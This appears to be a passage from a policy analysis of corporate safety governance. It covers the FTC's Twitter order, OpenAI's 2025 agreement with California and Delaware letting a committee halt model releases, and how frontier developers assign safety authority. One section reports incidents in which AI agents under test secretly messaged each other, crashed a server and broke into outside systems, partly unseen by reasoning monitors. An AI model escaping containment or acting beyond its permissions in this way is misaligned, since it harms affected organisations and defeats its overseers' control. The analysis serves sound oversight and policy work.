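X also relies on a California appeals court's ruling in a private lawsuit that Twitter's privacy policy had disclosed the advertising use. This is a fair point against the original complaint, but Twitter gave up its chance to contest the FTC's allegations when it settled. The state's Supreme Court has also agreed to review a separate question in the private case.

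Twelve states led by Iowa support the petition, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026), while privacy groups oppose it. In a public comment, Check My Ads (2026) argues that X's current leaders are themselves a serious risk to users' privacy.

### Early signs and the clauses that answer them

An agency can often see warning signs before it can prove a violation, such as a vacancy in a required position, a late quarterly report, the review team's move to another department, or the assessor's resignation. Tesla's general counsel, Dane Butswinkas, left in February 2019 after about two months, and Tesla announced his departure the day after Musk's post about 500,000 cars. He returned to his old law firm and may simply have preferred working there. Because such events often have innocent explanations, they should lead to questions and temporary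 safeguards rather than automatic fines.

Suppose a buyer takes Larkfield private on March 1 and becomes its only director, and the compliance officer resigns on March 9. Under an order like Twitter's, the agency would hear about the sale by March 15 but might not hear about the resignation. A better order would start by having Larkfield's board promise not to approve a merger unless the buyer agreed in writing to obey the order and keep three independent directors for the privacy committee.

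Twitter must keep a record of why anyone who worked on the order left, but it only has to send that record to the FTC if asked. The next clause could instead require Larkfield to report the departure of its compliance officer, or of any committee member, within two business days. The officer should be free to write to the agency separately, since a company will rarely report that someone left in protest.

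Larkfield also needs a replacement ready. The committee could approve two deputies in advance, one of whom would take over the day the post fell empty, with the same access and protection from dismissal as the previous officer. So many people left Twitter at once that two deputies there might have left too. If Larkfield lost both deputies, the order could require it to hire an outside compliance firm, approved by the agency, until the committee chose a permanent officer.

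At Twitter, the new subscription launched in the same week as the resignations, so a launch ban that starts only after 90 days without a permanent officer would have come too late. Larkfield's order could start the ban on the first day the company has neither a permanent nor an interim officer, and apply it to all launches that need a full privacy review except urgent security fixes. Such a ban would probably influence a wealthy owner more than a fine would. At the FTC's 2022 maximum of $46,517 a day, leaving a post empty for a year would have cost about $17 million, while Musk paid $44 billion for Twitter.

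If Larkfield will not let the committee veto changes to the review team, the order could at least require it to give the committee and the assessor 30 days' notice before cutting the team by more than a fifth or moving it to another manager. The order should also list the questions the agency may ask when it receives any of these notices: who is doing the work now, what they have reviewed since the change, which launches are planned, and who outside the company has access to users' data. Larkfield would have to answer within five days, and its owner would find it harder to call the questions harassment because the company had already agreed to them.

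## OpenAI's agreement on who can stop a model release

In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a committee of its nonprofit's board can halt the release of an AI model. The attorneys general obtained this safety term from a frontier developer without accusing it of breaking any law. The term goes further than the arrangements at Facebook, Tesla and Twitter, where none of the committees and officers had the power to keep a product off the market.

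### Why California and Delaware had leverage

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do most work at least as well as people), benefits all of humanity. OpenAI later ran its business through a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled. In 2024 it planned to turn that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its founding document, and to end the nonprofit's oversight.

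A software company can usually reorganise without asking a state attorney general, but a charity has less freedom because it must use its property for its stated purpose, and its directors may not transfer that property to investors for less than it is worth. A charity has no shareholders who could sue over such a transfer, so the law gives that job to the attorney general. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California relied on its charity supervision law, which also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California.

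Neither Delaware nor California had to show that OpenAI had done anything wrong. Either state could have asked a court to block the restructuring, and even a weak case would have hurt OpenAI, because investors hesitate to buy shares in a company whose structure a judge may undo. Delaware opened its review on October 9, 2024, and hired independent lawyers and an investment bank. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California investigated for a year and a half and won its concessions through "extensive negotiations". In 2025, after pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's oversight, and the two offices then spent months on the revised deal.

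California made the commitments a condition of not opposing OpenAI's restructuring; they did not settle a charge. The memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI's nonprofit contains no allegations and no fine. The state promised only that it "shall not object" to the restructuring. OpenAI could sign this more easily than a document that implied guilt, and California gave up much less than the FTC did when it released Facebook's executives from claims it did not yet know about. The memorandum reserves the state's other rights and leaves both sides free to litigate other matters, as California did when it sued OpenAI in November 2026.

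But a state can use this kind of leverage only once. After the restructuring closed, California could no longer credibly threaten to stop it. Most other developers also have no charity for a state to supervise. No charity controls the boards of Microsoft, Google or Anthropic, as Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, a commentary urging closer scrutiny of OpenAI's planned share sale. To get similar terms from one of those companies, a state would need a violation to settle or a new law.

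### What the committee can do

The restructuring left a nonprofit and a company, each with its own board. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special Class N shares that give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, but Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics of the restructuring, noted in November 2025 that it is not the only one that can. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the nonprofit's board, so its members owe their duties to the nonprofit and its mission, not to the company's investors.

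Paragraph 8 of the memorandum extends part of that duty to the company's directors. The company's certificate of incorporation must require them to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues". If delaying a model by a month would cost OpenAI $500 million in sales, its directors could not weigh that loss against the risk of releasing the model early, as directors of an ordinary company would.

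This addresses one of Rohit Chopra's objections to Facebook's privacy committee, whose members owed their duties to shareholders rather than users. It also puts the duty in the certificate, which is harder to change than a board resolution. But the mission is broad enough to allow some commercial reasons for releasing a model. A director could argue that the $500 million would pay for safety research, or that a less careful rival will otherwise take the lead. Both arguments concern the mission and may be sincere, so a judge would struggle to distinguish them from concern about the share price.

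The duty also applies only to "safety and security", a phrase that Aguilar and Bracy note the company's founding document does not define. It surely covers a decision to release a model that can write computer viruses, but may or may not cover a contract with the Pentagon or a new feature for teenagers. If the company decides which questions concern safety, it also decides when its directors may consider money, much as Tesla let Elon Musk judge which of his posts needed approval.

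Under paragraph 9, the nonprofit and the company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The right must be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. That practice is based on a resolution that the nonprofit's board adopted in September 2024. OpenAI has published neither the resolution nor the contract, but the state gets a copy of the contract.

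An approval right can work in two ways. If the company must wait for the committee's approval, a committee that has not seen the test results can delay a release by doing nothing. If the company may release a model unless the committee objects, the committee has to learn about a problem in time to object. The memorandum's wording fits the first reading better, but the word "effective" leaves room for the second.

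The committee's strongest power is in paragraph 11, which lets it require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model falls below the risk thresholds at which OpenAI's own policies would block it. Without that clause, OpenAI could weaken the committee by raising those thresholds. The clause also helps when a test result is doubtful. If a model scores just below the threshold for helping someone build a biological weapon, but the testers had only two days with it, the committee can ask for another two weeks of testing.

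The clause is less clear about models that OpenAI uses internally. The committee oversees safety practices in both "model development and deployment", so it can surely ask about training and testing. It is uncertain whether the committee can stop them, because halting a release is the most drastic step the paragraph names, and OpenAI could argue that stopping a training run goes further. The gap is serious because the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its models, not after a release.

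Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's, but may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. The chair also receives all the information that the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they get on safety. The memorandum names Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as the first chair.

This right is useful because a chair who sits in on a budget meeting can hear about a planned launch months before the safety review. But the chair learns only what managers tell the company's directors. If engineers find a fault and their managers do not report it to the board, paragraph 10 does not help Kolter find out. Facebook's committee has an outside assessor to help it learn of unreported problems.

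### Two boards with mostly the same members

In early September 2026 the nonprofit's board had ten directors, and all of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit is supposed to oversee the company, so nine people were largely overseeing themselves. Paragraph 14 addresses this modestly by requiring that, within a year of the restructuring, at least one more director serve only on the nonprofit's board.

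On September 9, about seven weeks before the late October deadline, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop a standard method of training language models from human feedback. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, says the appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum.

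OpenAI arguably fell short of California's wording, which refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit). Read strictly, this required one of the directors who held office in October 2025 to leave the company's board, which would have reduced the overlap between the two boards. OpenAI added a new director instead, and the same nine directors still serve on both boards. Delaware's version requires only two nonprofit-only directors, including the chair, and OpenAI clearly complied with that. California would gain little by insisting on the stricter reading, because an independent expert on AI risk is probably more useful to the committee than an existing director who has left the company's board.

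The overlap between the two boards still matters when the nonprofit's board votes. If all eleven directors vote on whether to narrow the committee's powers, Kolter and Christiano need four of the nine dual directors to join them to win a majority. Dual directors may also be the majority on the committee. Only its chair must stay off the company's board, and only Kolter and Christiano are off it, so if the committee has five members, at least three of them are also company directors.

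Directors who sit on both boards may still judge fairly, since none of them except Sam Altman, the chief executive, works for OpenAI. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a critique written just before Christiano's appointment, counted six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run the banks Nubank and BNY, which buy OpenAI's products. Paragraph 15 requires most of the company's directors to be independent "in the determination of the PBC Board", so the company's own board decides who qualifies, a weakness Facebook's order shares.

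The nonprofit has no shareholders, so no founder can vote Kolter out the way Mark Zuckerberg can vote out a member of Meta's board, but its directors can still lose their seats. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him then left the board. The memorandum has no rule about removing committee members, and it does not require the nonprofit to tell the state when one leaves.

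### What the state hears

Under paragraph 18, members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter. That allows for at least six meetings a year, more than most regulators have with a company they have not charged. The two sides plan the agenda together, and OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations and its progress towards the mission.

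The Safety and Security Committee does not have to attend any of these meetings, and the state has no right to question safety staff without managers present. If Kolter's committee delayed a model, the attorney general might first hear about it from the executives who wanted to release it. The state could ask for Kolter to attend, and refusing would look bad, but OpenAI would not clearly break the agreement by sending someone else.

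Paragraph 17 also requires the company to publish a report at least once a year that shows progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain found no such report in early September 2026, when the first was due within weeks. The paragraph sets no date, so OpenAI could argue that any report in 2026 would be on time. The report also does not have to mention the committee, so an account of medical research and charitable grants might satisfy the wording without revealing whether anyone had stopped a release.

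Critics want OpenAI to disclose more. Not For Private Gain asks it to explain what counts as a safety decision, list when the committee delayed a model or required safeguards, and report how much staff and money the committee has. OpenAI could publish most of this without helping a competitor. It would have a better reason to withhold details of a specific weakness in a model before fixing it.

### What the memorandum leaves out

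OpenAI's agreement doesn't require anyone to sign a certificate like the one Zuckerberg signs at Facebook. No named person has to state that the company brought every release to the committee or gave it all the relevant test results. If the company withheld a bad result, investigators would have to work out who knew about it and who should have disclosed it.

The agreement sets no penalties for a breach. If OpenAI released a model that the committee had told it to hold, California could sue, but a judge would have trouble setting compensation because the state's residents might not have lost any measurable sum. The judge could order OpenAI to withdraw the model, but that would do little about any harm already done. An agreed penalty for each day the model stayed available would avoid the need to measure losses.

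The state would first have to show that the memorandum is a binding contract, and it has good arguments for this. Both sides signed the document, each got something from it, and neither can end it alone. Unlike Facebook's order, it has no expiry date. OpenAI might answer that most of the numbered paragraphs appear under the heading "Representations" and describe what it planned to do. That answer is weak because the list begins with the words "It is therefore agreed".

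Another difficulty is that only the nonprofit is a party to the agreement, although several of the promises concern what the company will do. California would therefore sue the nonprofit, which could then instruct or replace the company's directors. Paragraph 24 makes suing the nonprofit easier by sending disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco and recording that both sides accept the court's authority, so the state does not have to argue about whether a Delaware nonprofit belongs in a California court.

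California's attorney general could also sue the nonprofit's directors under charity law if they neglected their duties, and such a suit would not depend on the memorandum. In a dispute over safety, the directors may fear that more than a claim for breach of contract.

The state's promise not to object was also conditional on OpenAI having disclosed all facts material to the review. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) quotes campaigners who thought evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI suggested that the company had withheld such facts, and who asked the attorney general to revisit the deal. If they were right, California would be free to object. But a court would be reluctant to undo a restructuring after investors had put in many billions of dollars, so the condition is more useful for bargaining than for threatening to reverse the deal.

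The memorandum gives the committee no staff of its own. *OpenAI Report Card* overstates the agreement when it says that the nonprofit must properly staff and resource the committee. Paragraph 13 requires the company to provide, free of charge, the staff and services that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If the company and the nonprofit disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. So the nonprofit could demand engineers for the committee, and the company would have to supply them if the need was reasonable.

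Those engineers would still be company employees, and their careers would depend on the people whose work they were checking. The nonprofit could avoid this by hiring its own engineers. Ten specialists at $1 million a year would cost $10 million, or 1% of the $1 billion the nonprofit said in March 2026 it planned to spend over the next year. Cost is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of staff. Nine of the directors who could make the request also sit on the board that would receive it, and they may not see the need.

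California also has no veto over changes to the committee's authority. Under paragraph 11, the nonprofit only has to give "advance notice" of material changes. By contrast, before the nonprofit consents to a sale of control, a new mission for the company or a reduction in its Class N rights, it must give the state at least 21 days' written notice with all the material facts, and the state can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

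| Change | Notice to California | Can the state charge the nonprofit for experts? |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of control, or a new mission for the company | At least 21 days, with all material facts | Yes |
| Loss of the nonprofit's right to appoint the company's directors | At least 21 days, with all material facts | Yes |
| Material change to the committee's authority | In advance, with no minimum period | No |
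| Material amendment to the contract on the approval right | A copy "promptly", which may mean afterwards | No |

OpenAI could thus tell the attorney general on a Friday that the committee would lose part of its authority on Monday, leaving the state the weekend to decide whether to go to court. Completely removing the committee's power to halt releases would probably break the agreement, because paragraph 11 also provides that the committee "will continue to have" it. A narrower change, such as giving the committee only five days to review each model, would be harder to challenge because the nonprofit could claim that the power was intact.

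### Delaware's version

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, put her conditions in a Statement of No Objection rather than a memorandum. Most of them match California's, including the duty to consider only the mission, the chair who does not sit on the company's board, and the power to halt a release even when its risks fall below the thresholds. The Delaware Department of Justice calls the committee "a critical decision maker" on safety. Only California obtained a promise about keeping OpenAI's headquarters in the state.

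Delaware will receive advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", a phrase that may cover more than changes to the committee's authority. Delaware's clause is otherwise no stronger than California's, because notice does not let the attorney general block a change.

Having two agreements is useful even where they overlap, because if one attorney general loses office, runs short of money or decides that a fight with a large employer is unwise, the other can still act. The states also have different legal advantages. OpenAI could object that California is regulating the board of a Delaware corporation, but it could not make this objection to Delaware. California's courts can reach OpenAI's headquarters, most of its leaders and much of its charitable property.

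### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the committee uses its power came from testimony in a lawsuit in which the states took no part. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued the company and Altman over its shift from its original nonprofit purpose. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Kolter testified on May 12 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that many other times its requests for information or more data had delayed a model before the final review. He said he had met no pushback.

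The chair's sworn testimony suggests that OpenAI's committee reviews models before release instead of hearing about them later. No one has shown as much for Facebook's privacy committee. The informal delays may be as important as the formal ones, because a company that expects detailed questions has a reason to finish its tests before it asks for approval.

In the quoted passage, Kolter did not identify the models or say how long the delays lasted and what OpenAI changed as a result. "Requested" is milder than "required". The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it asked for delays they could easily accept. The committee had its powers from September 2024, so one or both delays may have come before the states' agreement. The agreement may have usefully preserved a practice that already worked, but the two delays do not prove that it changed anyone's behaviour.

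Christiano's appointment is encouraging because part-time directors need to know which questions to ask. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A director who believes that is unlikely to approve a release just to be agreeable. He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee is hard to judge by that standard because OpenAI publishes so little about its work.

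### The critics' case

Not For Private Gain reviewed the agreement paragraph by paragraph in its September critique. Its authors, who come from the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, had opposed the restructuring, but they rated OpenAI compliant on five of twenty commitments, including the one on halting releases. They presumed compliance on eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested a breach. They rated three as potentially noncompliant: the mission-only duty, the support for the nonprofit, and the independence of the company's board. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

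Their claim about the mission-only duty is the hardest to prove. They argue that the Hugging Face break-in was foreseeable and that OpenAI resumed testing too soon after earlier warnings. That may show poor judgment, but it does not show that directors thought about profits when they should have thought about the mission, or that the decision ever reached them. The authors acknowledge they do not know whether the committee played any role before the break-in. OpenAI has since said that the committee is overseeing its investigation.

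The complaint about staff is stronger. The critics found no public sign that the nonprofit had anyone working on oversight of the company, although it had hired people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's case that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, which it makes sense to do at the company, where the models are. But if he sees the nonprofit mainly as a source of grants, he has little reason to have it pay for its own engineers to check the company's work.

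OpenAI does not appear to have answered the critique publicly. It also did not respond when the news site TechCrunch asked what Kolter thought of its approach to safety after the summer's incidents, according to the Ukrainian report *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). The closest thing to a defence is Christiano's remark that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members, the board and the company's leaders took the risks. He wrote that on the day he joined, so it reflects his conversations with them more than experience of their decisions.

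### How the committee compares with Facebook's

| | Facebook's Independent Privacy Committee | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The board appoints independent directors whom a separate nominating committee recommends | No rule, except that the chair must sit only on the nonprofit's board |
| Removal | Two-thirds of all shareholder votes to remove a director for good-faith committee work; weaker protection in other cases | No protection |
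| Subject | The privacy programme and compliance with the order | Safety and security, which the memorandum does not define |
| Power | Can block the dismissal of the assessor and compliance officers, but not a product | Can require safeguards and halt a release |
| Information | Quarterly briefings, and private meetings with an outside assessor | The chair attends the company's board meetings and receives its papers |
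| Staff | None of its own, but it can draw on the assessor's work | None of its own, though the nonprofit can demand staff from the company |
| Sanction | Contempt of court and civil penalties | A lawsuit in San Francisco, with no set penalty |

Unlike Facebook's committee, which can find out a good deal about a risky product but cannot stop it, OpenAI's can stop a product but depends largely on the company to learn that it is risky. OpenAI's arrangement is probably better when managers are honest, because the directors can act on what they hear. It is worse when managers hide a problem, because directors will not halt a release they think is safe.

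OpenAI's gaps would also be easier to close than Facebook's. Giving Facebook's committee a veto would take a new agreement with Meta or a court victory, and Meta is still fighting lesser changes. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's board could hire staff for the committee, publish the contract on its approval right and send Kolter to the quarterly meetings with California. The board would not need either state's consent, and the votes of six of its eleven directors would be enough.

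## Who holds safety authority inside a frontier AI developer

The directors who can halt a release at OpenAI rely on the company's staff to tell them when to do so. A settlement can strengthen the staff's authority by protecting a power that someone already has or by creating a new one. Protecting an existing power should be easier to negotiate, because a company that tells the public its safety team can delay a launch will look odd if it refuses to promise a state the same thing.

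### Six powers

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on Monday. On the Thursday before, a tester finds that it gives much better help with making a biological weapon than the previous model did. The safety team can act only if someone tells it about the result and the launch date. The team must then be able to run its own tests, including on a version without safeguards, because users may find ways around them. If the result holds up, the team needs the power to delay the release.

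Delaying a model's release does not stop engineers from using it inside the company, or stop a training run that is making it more capable. The safety team needs separate authority to halt training or internal use. It also needs control over staff and computing power. If a full set of tests would occupy 500 chips for four days and the team controls 100 chips, the tests will take 20 days. The head of the team also needs protection from removal, or they may lose the job for using any of these powers.

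### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the older of its two documents on dangerous capabilities, dates from April 2025 and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

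OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership, which an appendix defines as the chief executive or a designee, appoints the group's members and can approve or reject its recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee oversees decisions on those recommendations. As chief executive, Sam Altman can therefore choose his advisers and reject their advice. Senior leaders are probably harder to ignore than a junior safety team, but some of them may also be responsible for products that their advice would delay.

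In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. But OpenAI designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53, so that is the one California can fine OpenAI for breaking.

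| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a release | The leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Nobody named; readers must look in the older framework's appendix |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered in some cases, for the risk that a model evades oversight |
| A model that becomes too dangerous during development | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | No express duty to stop |
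| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them if it thinks a release warrants it | OpenAI "may" ask for outside input |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a watered-down version of the older one. That is fair for most of these rows, though the contrast on outside testers is smaller than the critics suggest, because the older promise is also conditional. OpenAI had an obvious reason to promise less in the newer document, because a law that fines a company for breaking its published promises gives it an incentive to make fewer.

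The older Preparedness Framework still has some legal weight. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so OpenAI would risk breaking the law if it advertised the framework while ignoring it. But the state would have to prove that a statement was misleading, and the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

Under the newer framework, a model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development and internal use (where applicable)". This implies that somebody has the authority to give or refuse approval, and the state could use a settlement to specify who.

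OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes to this framework and decide which ones are needed. The Safety Advisory Group, the head of safety systems and several other executives may propose changes. OpenAI presents material updates to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight". The committee can halt a model, but OpenAI is not expressly required to get its approval before changing the rules for assessing models.

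### Anthropic's officer and its Trust

Anthropic gives more formal authority to one employee, the responsible scaling officer. Before its rewrite in early 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping this post and to giving staff a way to report breaches anonymously. The officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model was safe enough to train further or deploy, and told the board before going ahead. The officer was also responsible for checking whether the policy had enough resources.

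A shared decision is stronger than a recommendation, because the chief executive needs the officer's agreement. But the policy did not explain what would happen if the two disagreed, and it did not protect the officer from dismissal. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, is a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer. Dismissing a co-founder over safety would be embarrassing, which gives him some informal protection. But he also helps lead the research he has to judge.

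Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on July 8, 2026, relies heavily on Risk Reports, which set out the dangers of the company's models and its reasons for continuing. Some of the checks on these reports belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint a majority of its board. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly.

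The Trust can also withhold its approval in one situation, when Anthropic wants to proceed partly because its model adds little to the danger that rival models already pose. This argument is known as marginal risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the rewritten policy, the board and the Trust must both approve a report that relies on it. The rule is well targeted, because under competitive pressure almost any release can look harmless compared with what rivals have already done. It does not apply if Anthropic concludes that the risk is acceptable without the comparison.

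A commenter on an older forum post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice. The powers the Trust gained in 2026 partly address this concern, but its strongest power, choosing directors, works too slowly to stop an imminent launch.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three companies are less specific about who makes these decisions. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve the response when a model reaches a warning threshold. That September, the company extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Under Meta's framework, also from February 2025, reviewers assess the remaining risk, and a leadership team then approves the release, asks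 for more tests or requires more safeguards. xAI's August 2025 framework assigns an owner to each main risk and allows the company to shut down a dangerous system temporarily, but does not specify who would order the shutdown.

The table compares what these 2025 documents, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's policy before the rewrite give the people closest to the safety work.

| Power | OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Anthropic: responsible scaling officer | Google DeepMind: safety councils | Meta: risk reviewers | xAI: risk owners |
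|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To be told | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not specified |
| To test | Can ask for more tests | Oversees testing duties | Review test results | Assess results; leaders can order more tests | Not specified |
| To delay a release | Recommends | Decides with the chief executive | Can withhold approval of a response plan | Advise | Not specified |
| To stop training or internal use | Recommends | Decides with the chief executive | Review some internal use | Advise | Not specified |
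| To command staff and computing power | No | Oversees resources | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| To be safe from removal | No | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

Google's councils look strong here partly because their members are senior people, not the staff who run the tests. A tester at Google DeepMind may have no more say than one at Meta. Founders also matter, since Mark Zuckerberg can outvote everyone else at Meta, and Elon Musk runs SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026.

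A company can revise its own framework, as Anthropic did, so a state that wants to preserve a power in it should copy the clause into the settlement word for word. If the settlement refers only to "the company's framework," the company could later remove that power by changing the framework.

### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

No company in the table clearly gives its safety staff control over computing power. OpenAI came close to promising this in July 2023, when it created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, which was to receive 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by that date, spread over four years.

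Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than eleven months after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received anything near that share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

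The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it referred to what OpenAI had in July 2023. Call that amount 100 units. On one reading, the team would get 20 units spread over four years, or 5 a year. If OpenAI's total then grew to 400 units, the team's share would be:

5 ÷ 400 = 1.25%

On a more generous reading, the team would get 20 units every year, still only 5% of the larger total. OpenAI did not publish a schedule, so outsiders could not tell which reading was right or whether the company was following either. The team could ask for chips, but the people who allocated them could refuse without breaching a contract with anyone outside the company.

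Four days after the news of the team's dissolution, OpenAI and fifteen other organisations agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), promising to assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" for safety. Unlike OpenAI's earlier promise, which included a number, this wording lets each company decide how much is enough.

### Warnings and departures in 2026

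Incidents at OpenAI in 2026 tested the power to stop internal use of AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, which drew on OpenAI's own disclosures, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages there since May 12. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking skills, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and agents later broke into Hugging Face.

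OpenAI staff considered stopping the tests and decided against it, so somebody there evidently could have stopped them. The staff seem not to have understood what the agents were doing. OpenAI had tools for monitoring the models' written reasoning, but acknowledged that these "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". A safety team with a veto could have made the same mistake with the same information.

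Release authority would not have helped with these unreleased models either, and other developers have had the same problem. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed an incident that occurred during testing.

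OpenAI acted faster in August, pausing some of its training and testing when a forthcoming model called Astra approached the Critical threshold for hacking. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had not yet updated the Preparedness Framework to specify safeguards for a model at that level. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI can stop training when its leaders agree. It is not publicly known whether the Safety Advisory Group asked for the pause or agreed to the restart.

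Several people with safety responsibilities also left their posts during the year. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards against misuse, resigned in February. That same month, OpenAI broke up a small team that had promoted the company's mission internally. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure in July, days before the Hugging Face attack. None of these departures proves that a company silenced anyone.

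A lot of safety authority can depend on one person. OpenAI's head of safety systems is one of the few officials entitled to propose changes to the company's Frontier Governance Framework. A successor inherits that right but needs time to learn which test results to distrust and which managers tend to report problems late. The framework sets no deadline for filling the post and does not require OpenAI to tell the Safety and Security Committee why the previous head left.

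### How the EU code divides responsibility

A settlement can use an existing division of labour. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" (large-scale) risks to public health, safety or society. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

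In that chapter, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) divides responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages the risks.
- The executives whose work creates the risks, such as the heads of research and product, own them and have to manage them.
- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work.
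- Internal auditors, and outside ones where appropriate, check whether the system is adequate and report to the overseers.

The code allows some flexibility, but a company that follows this division can presume it has met the requirement. The most useful part is the separation between the second and third jobs, which means the executive who monitors the risks may not also run research or product development. A chief science officer who is also the responsible scaling officer would not qualify for the monitoring job, though Anthropic could give that job to someone else.

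The code also requires the company's top management to make sure these people have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Standards rarely list computing power. The word "appropriate" weakens the requirement, much as "reasonably designed" did in the LabMD order. A state could keep the list but replace "appropriate" with numbers, such as a fixed count of chip-hours each quarter.

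The code is weaker on the power to stop a model. A company may continue developing, using or selling a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, but the code does not give the monitoring executive a veto over that finding. Staff who take well-founded concerns about systemic risk to the authorities are protected from retaliation, but an executive has no comparable protection if the chief executive dismisses them for asking for more tests.

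A company can satisfy an oversight rule by assigning the oversight to a subsidiary's board. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. They may be able to keep a model off the European market, but it is much less clear that they could stop a training run in the United States, where the parent company makes the decision. A settlement should therefore give oversight to a board that controls the company doing the training.

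### The White House Accord's safety teams

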